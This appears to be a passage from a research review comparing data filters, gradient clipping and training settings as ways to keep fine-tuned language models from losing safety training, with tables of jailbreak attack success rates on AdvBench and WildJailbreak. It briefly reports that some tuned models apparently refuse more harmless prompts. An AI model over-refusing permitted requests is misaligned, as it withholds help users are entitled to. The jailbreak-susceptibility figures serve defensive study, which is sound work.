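| Qwen2.5-7B | Task | 59.1% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASR | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Task | 46.5% | 46.8% | 46.4% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | ASR | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Task | 54.2% | 55.0% | 58.1% | 56.3% |

Qwen3-4B's attack success rate changed little with the share of data the filter kept. It stayed between 2.7% and 6.0% when the filter kept 10% to 40% of the data, and was 6.6% when it kept 60%. If random selection used the standard 20%, filtering led to a lower attack success rate than random selection even with three times as much data, so the benefit can't come only from training on less data.

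The task averages make the filter look better than they should, because they combine learning a new dataset with remembering earlier ones, and the filter mainly helped with remembering. These are the percentage-point changes in medical accuracy during the stage that trained on medical questions.

| Model | All data | Random selection | Middling gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +4.0 | +2.8 | +2.0 |
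| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.1 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.9 | +3.1 | +0.4 |

With the filter, Qwen3-4B learned almost nothing from the medical data. It scored 69.9% on mathematics right after the mathematics stage, compared with 76.6% for the model trained on all the data. After all four stages, however, it scored 61.8%, while the other model had fallen to 40.4%. The filter might therefore suit a developer who fine-tunes repeatedly, but one who wants the best possible medical model would do better with random samples and some other protection for safety.

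### Whether size or direction does the harm

Conflict may still matter even though this filter succeeds, because the inner product depends on gradient length as well as direction. In a sample of Dolly, the average gradient length was 16.77 in the group with the largest gradients and 3.89 in the group with mid-sized ones. If every example's gradient had a cosine of −0.1 with the safety gradient, an average example from the first group would do about 4.3 times as much damage to safety, to first order, as one from the second. Selecting by size would then remove most of the conflict without measuring it.

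The developers ran only a preliminary test of gradient direction. They compared gradients with the direction from the safety-trained model back to the original pre-trained one, using the parameters that changed most between the two. In the last layer of a Qwen2.5 model, the average cosine similarity was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for medium ones. For Llama, the figures were 0.104 and 0.102. The middle layers showed no difference in either model.

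The paper interprets this as tentative evidence that samples with large gradients undo safety training. But training moves the model against the gradient, so under the paper's definitions a positive cosine means the model moves away from its pre-trained state. Unless the code uses the opposite sign, the result contradicts the paper's explanation.

A second test used gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradients without removing any samples. The best setting lowered the ASR of Qwen2.5-7B only from 36.7% to 31.2%. The developers conclude that the choice of samples matters more than the size of the gradients. However, they trained with AdamW, whose rescaling may undo much of the clipping. A cleaner test would compare two sets of samples with gradients of the same size, where only one set conflicts with safety.

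Answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the samples with the largest gradients, 54.6 in the middle group and 201.7 in the samples with the smallest gradients. The longest answers were the safest here, whereas LARF and DataShield tend to flag long answers as harmful, and SQSD's developers found very short ones nearly harmless. These findings come from different models and training settings, so a developer shouldn't treat answer length as a general sign of risk.

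### Learning rate, batch size and number of updates

The damage to safety may also depend more on how a developer trains than on which samples they use. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on all of Dolly and varied only the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes and the number of batches averaged before each update. The best combination lowered the ASR from 15.96% to 4.62%. The model's score on MT-Bench, which rates answers to general instructions from 1 to 10, rose from 4.46 to 4.89.

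Slower training can look safer because the model has learned less. To check for this, the slower settings were given extra passes, and some still reached a similar MT-Bench score at a lower ASR. The trade-off was less favourable on Alpaca, where the ASR fell from 18.46% to 8.08% but the MT-Bench score also fell, from 4.98 to 4.67.

The Dolly result also looks weaker on other tests. The table compares ordinary and tuned settings on AdvBench, which contains harmful requests stated plainly, and WildJailbreak, which disguises them. The last two columns give scores on complicated but harmless prompts, where higher is better.

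| Model | AdvBench ASR, ordinary | AdvBench ASR, tuned | WildJailbreak ASR, ordinary | WildJailbreak ASR, tuned | Harmless prompts, ordinary | Harmless prompts, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 15.96% | 4.62% | 57.50% | 48.85% | 80.48 | 74.76 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.46% | 13.27% | 83.10% | 66.70% | 88.57 | 80.00 |
| Phi-3 | 49.04% | 18.27% | 79.95% | 65.65% | 82.86 | 77.62 |

Tuning lowered the ASR on plain requests by 63% to 79%, but disguised requests still succeeded about half the time or more. All three models also did worse on harmless prompts, so part of the improvement may come from refusing more. If the team chose the settings using the final test requests, the tuned figures are also slightly too good. Even so, tuning needs no safety data or scoring, and it achieved about as much on AdvBench as many filters do on their own tests.

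### Tuned baselines and equal numbers of updates

A filter can look much more useful than it is if the unfiltered model was trained with poor settings. Lowering the learning rate to a fifth of its original value cut the ASR for SQSD's riskiest Dolly group from 71% to 14%. Fraser and colleagues point out that most teams run each experiment once with fixed settings because of the cost, and that the effects of the learning rate and the optimiser remain largely unexplored.

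The ranking of defences can change with the settings too. *AsFT* (2025), which presents a method for restricting the direction of updates, reports that SafeInstr works well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and that harmful responses rise quickly outside it. A comparison at a single learning rate may therefore favour whichever method suits that rate.

The number of updates also needs to match, especially if drift causes the damage. A random-removal control with the same number of passes ensures this. Another option is to train every model for a fixed number of updates, though models with less data would then repeat their samples more often.

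A fair study could compare the full data, a random 80% and the filtered 80%, training on each at four learning rates with three random seeds. These 36 runs would be practical with LoRA on a small model. The most useful result would be the ASR of each version at the same level of task performance. If the full data at a low learning rate matched the filtered data on both measures, developers would have little reason to compute gradients for every sample.

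The SafeTulu data could also be used to test more specifically what causes the damage. Reddy and colleagues suggest removing only the mathematics samples that contain Python error messages and checking whether the ASR falls. This could show whether a particular kind of sample is harmful or merely tends to rank high.

### Why a partial reduction can still be useful

A defender of filtering can accept that conflict isn't the only cause of the damage, because a filter can be useful without preventing all of it. The experiment by Guo and colleagues shows that avoiding conflict makes the damage less severe. ASRs of 54% and 83% are both unacceptable for a public assistant, so a developer would need other measures in either case. In the milder conditions of SafeTulu, filtering out 20% of the data lowered the ASR more than random removal did for all four models, with little loss on most tasks.

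Filters also combine easily with other measures, since they change only the data. A developer can filter a dataset, train on it with LoRA at a low learning rate, and finish by training on a few refusal examples. The paper that introduces the gradient-size filter suggests combining it with O-LoRA, which trains each new task in directions perpendicular to those of earlier tasks. O-LoRA alone reduced Qwen3-4B's ASR to 6.8%, compared with 6.0% for the filter, and gave a slightly higher task average than the filter did.

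The benefits may overlap, though, as they did for the two halves of DualSelect. The recovery results are the strongest argument against filtering, because if 50 refusals can repair a model after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless samples, a filter may add little. But after full-parameter training, the repair lowered the BoolQ accuracy of Align-10k by 10.6 points, and Guo and colleagues didn't report whether the repaired models refused more harmless requests. A filter would be worth using if it reduced the number of refusals a developer had to add, or the over-refusal that came with them, but neither effect has been measured yet.
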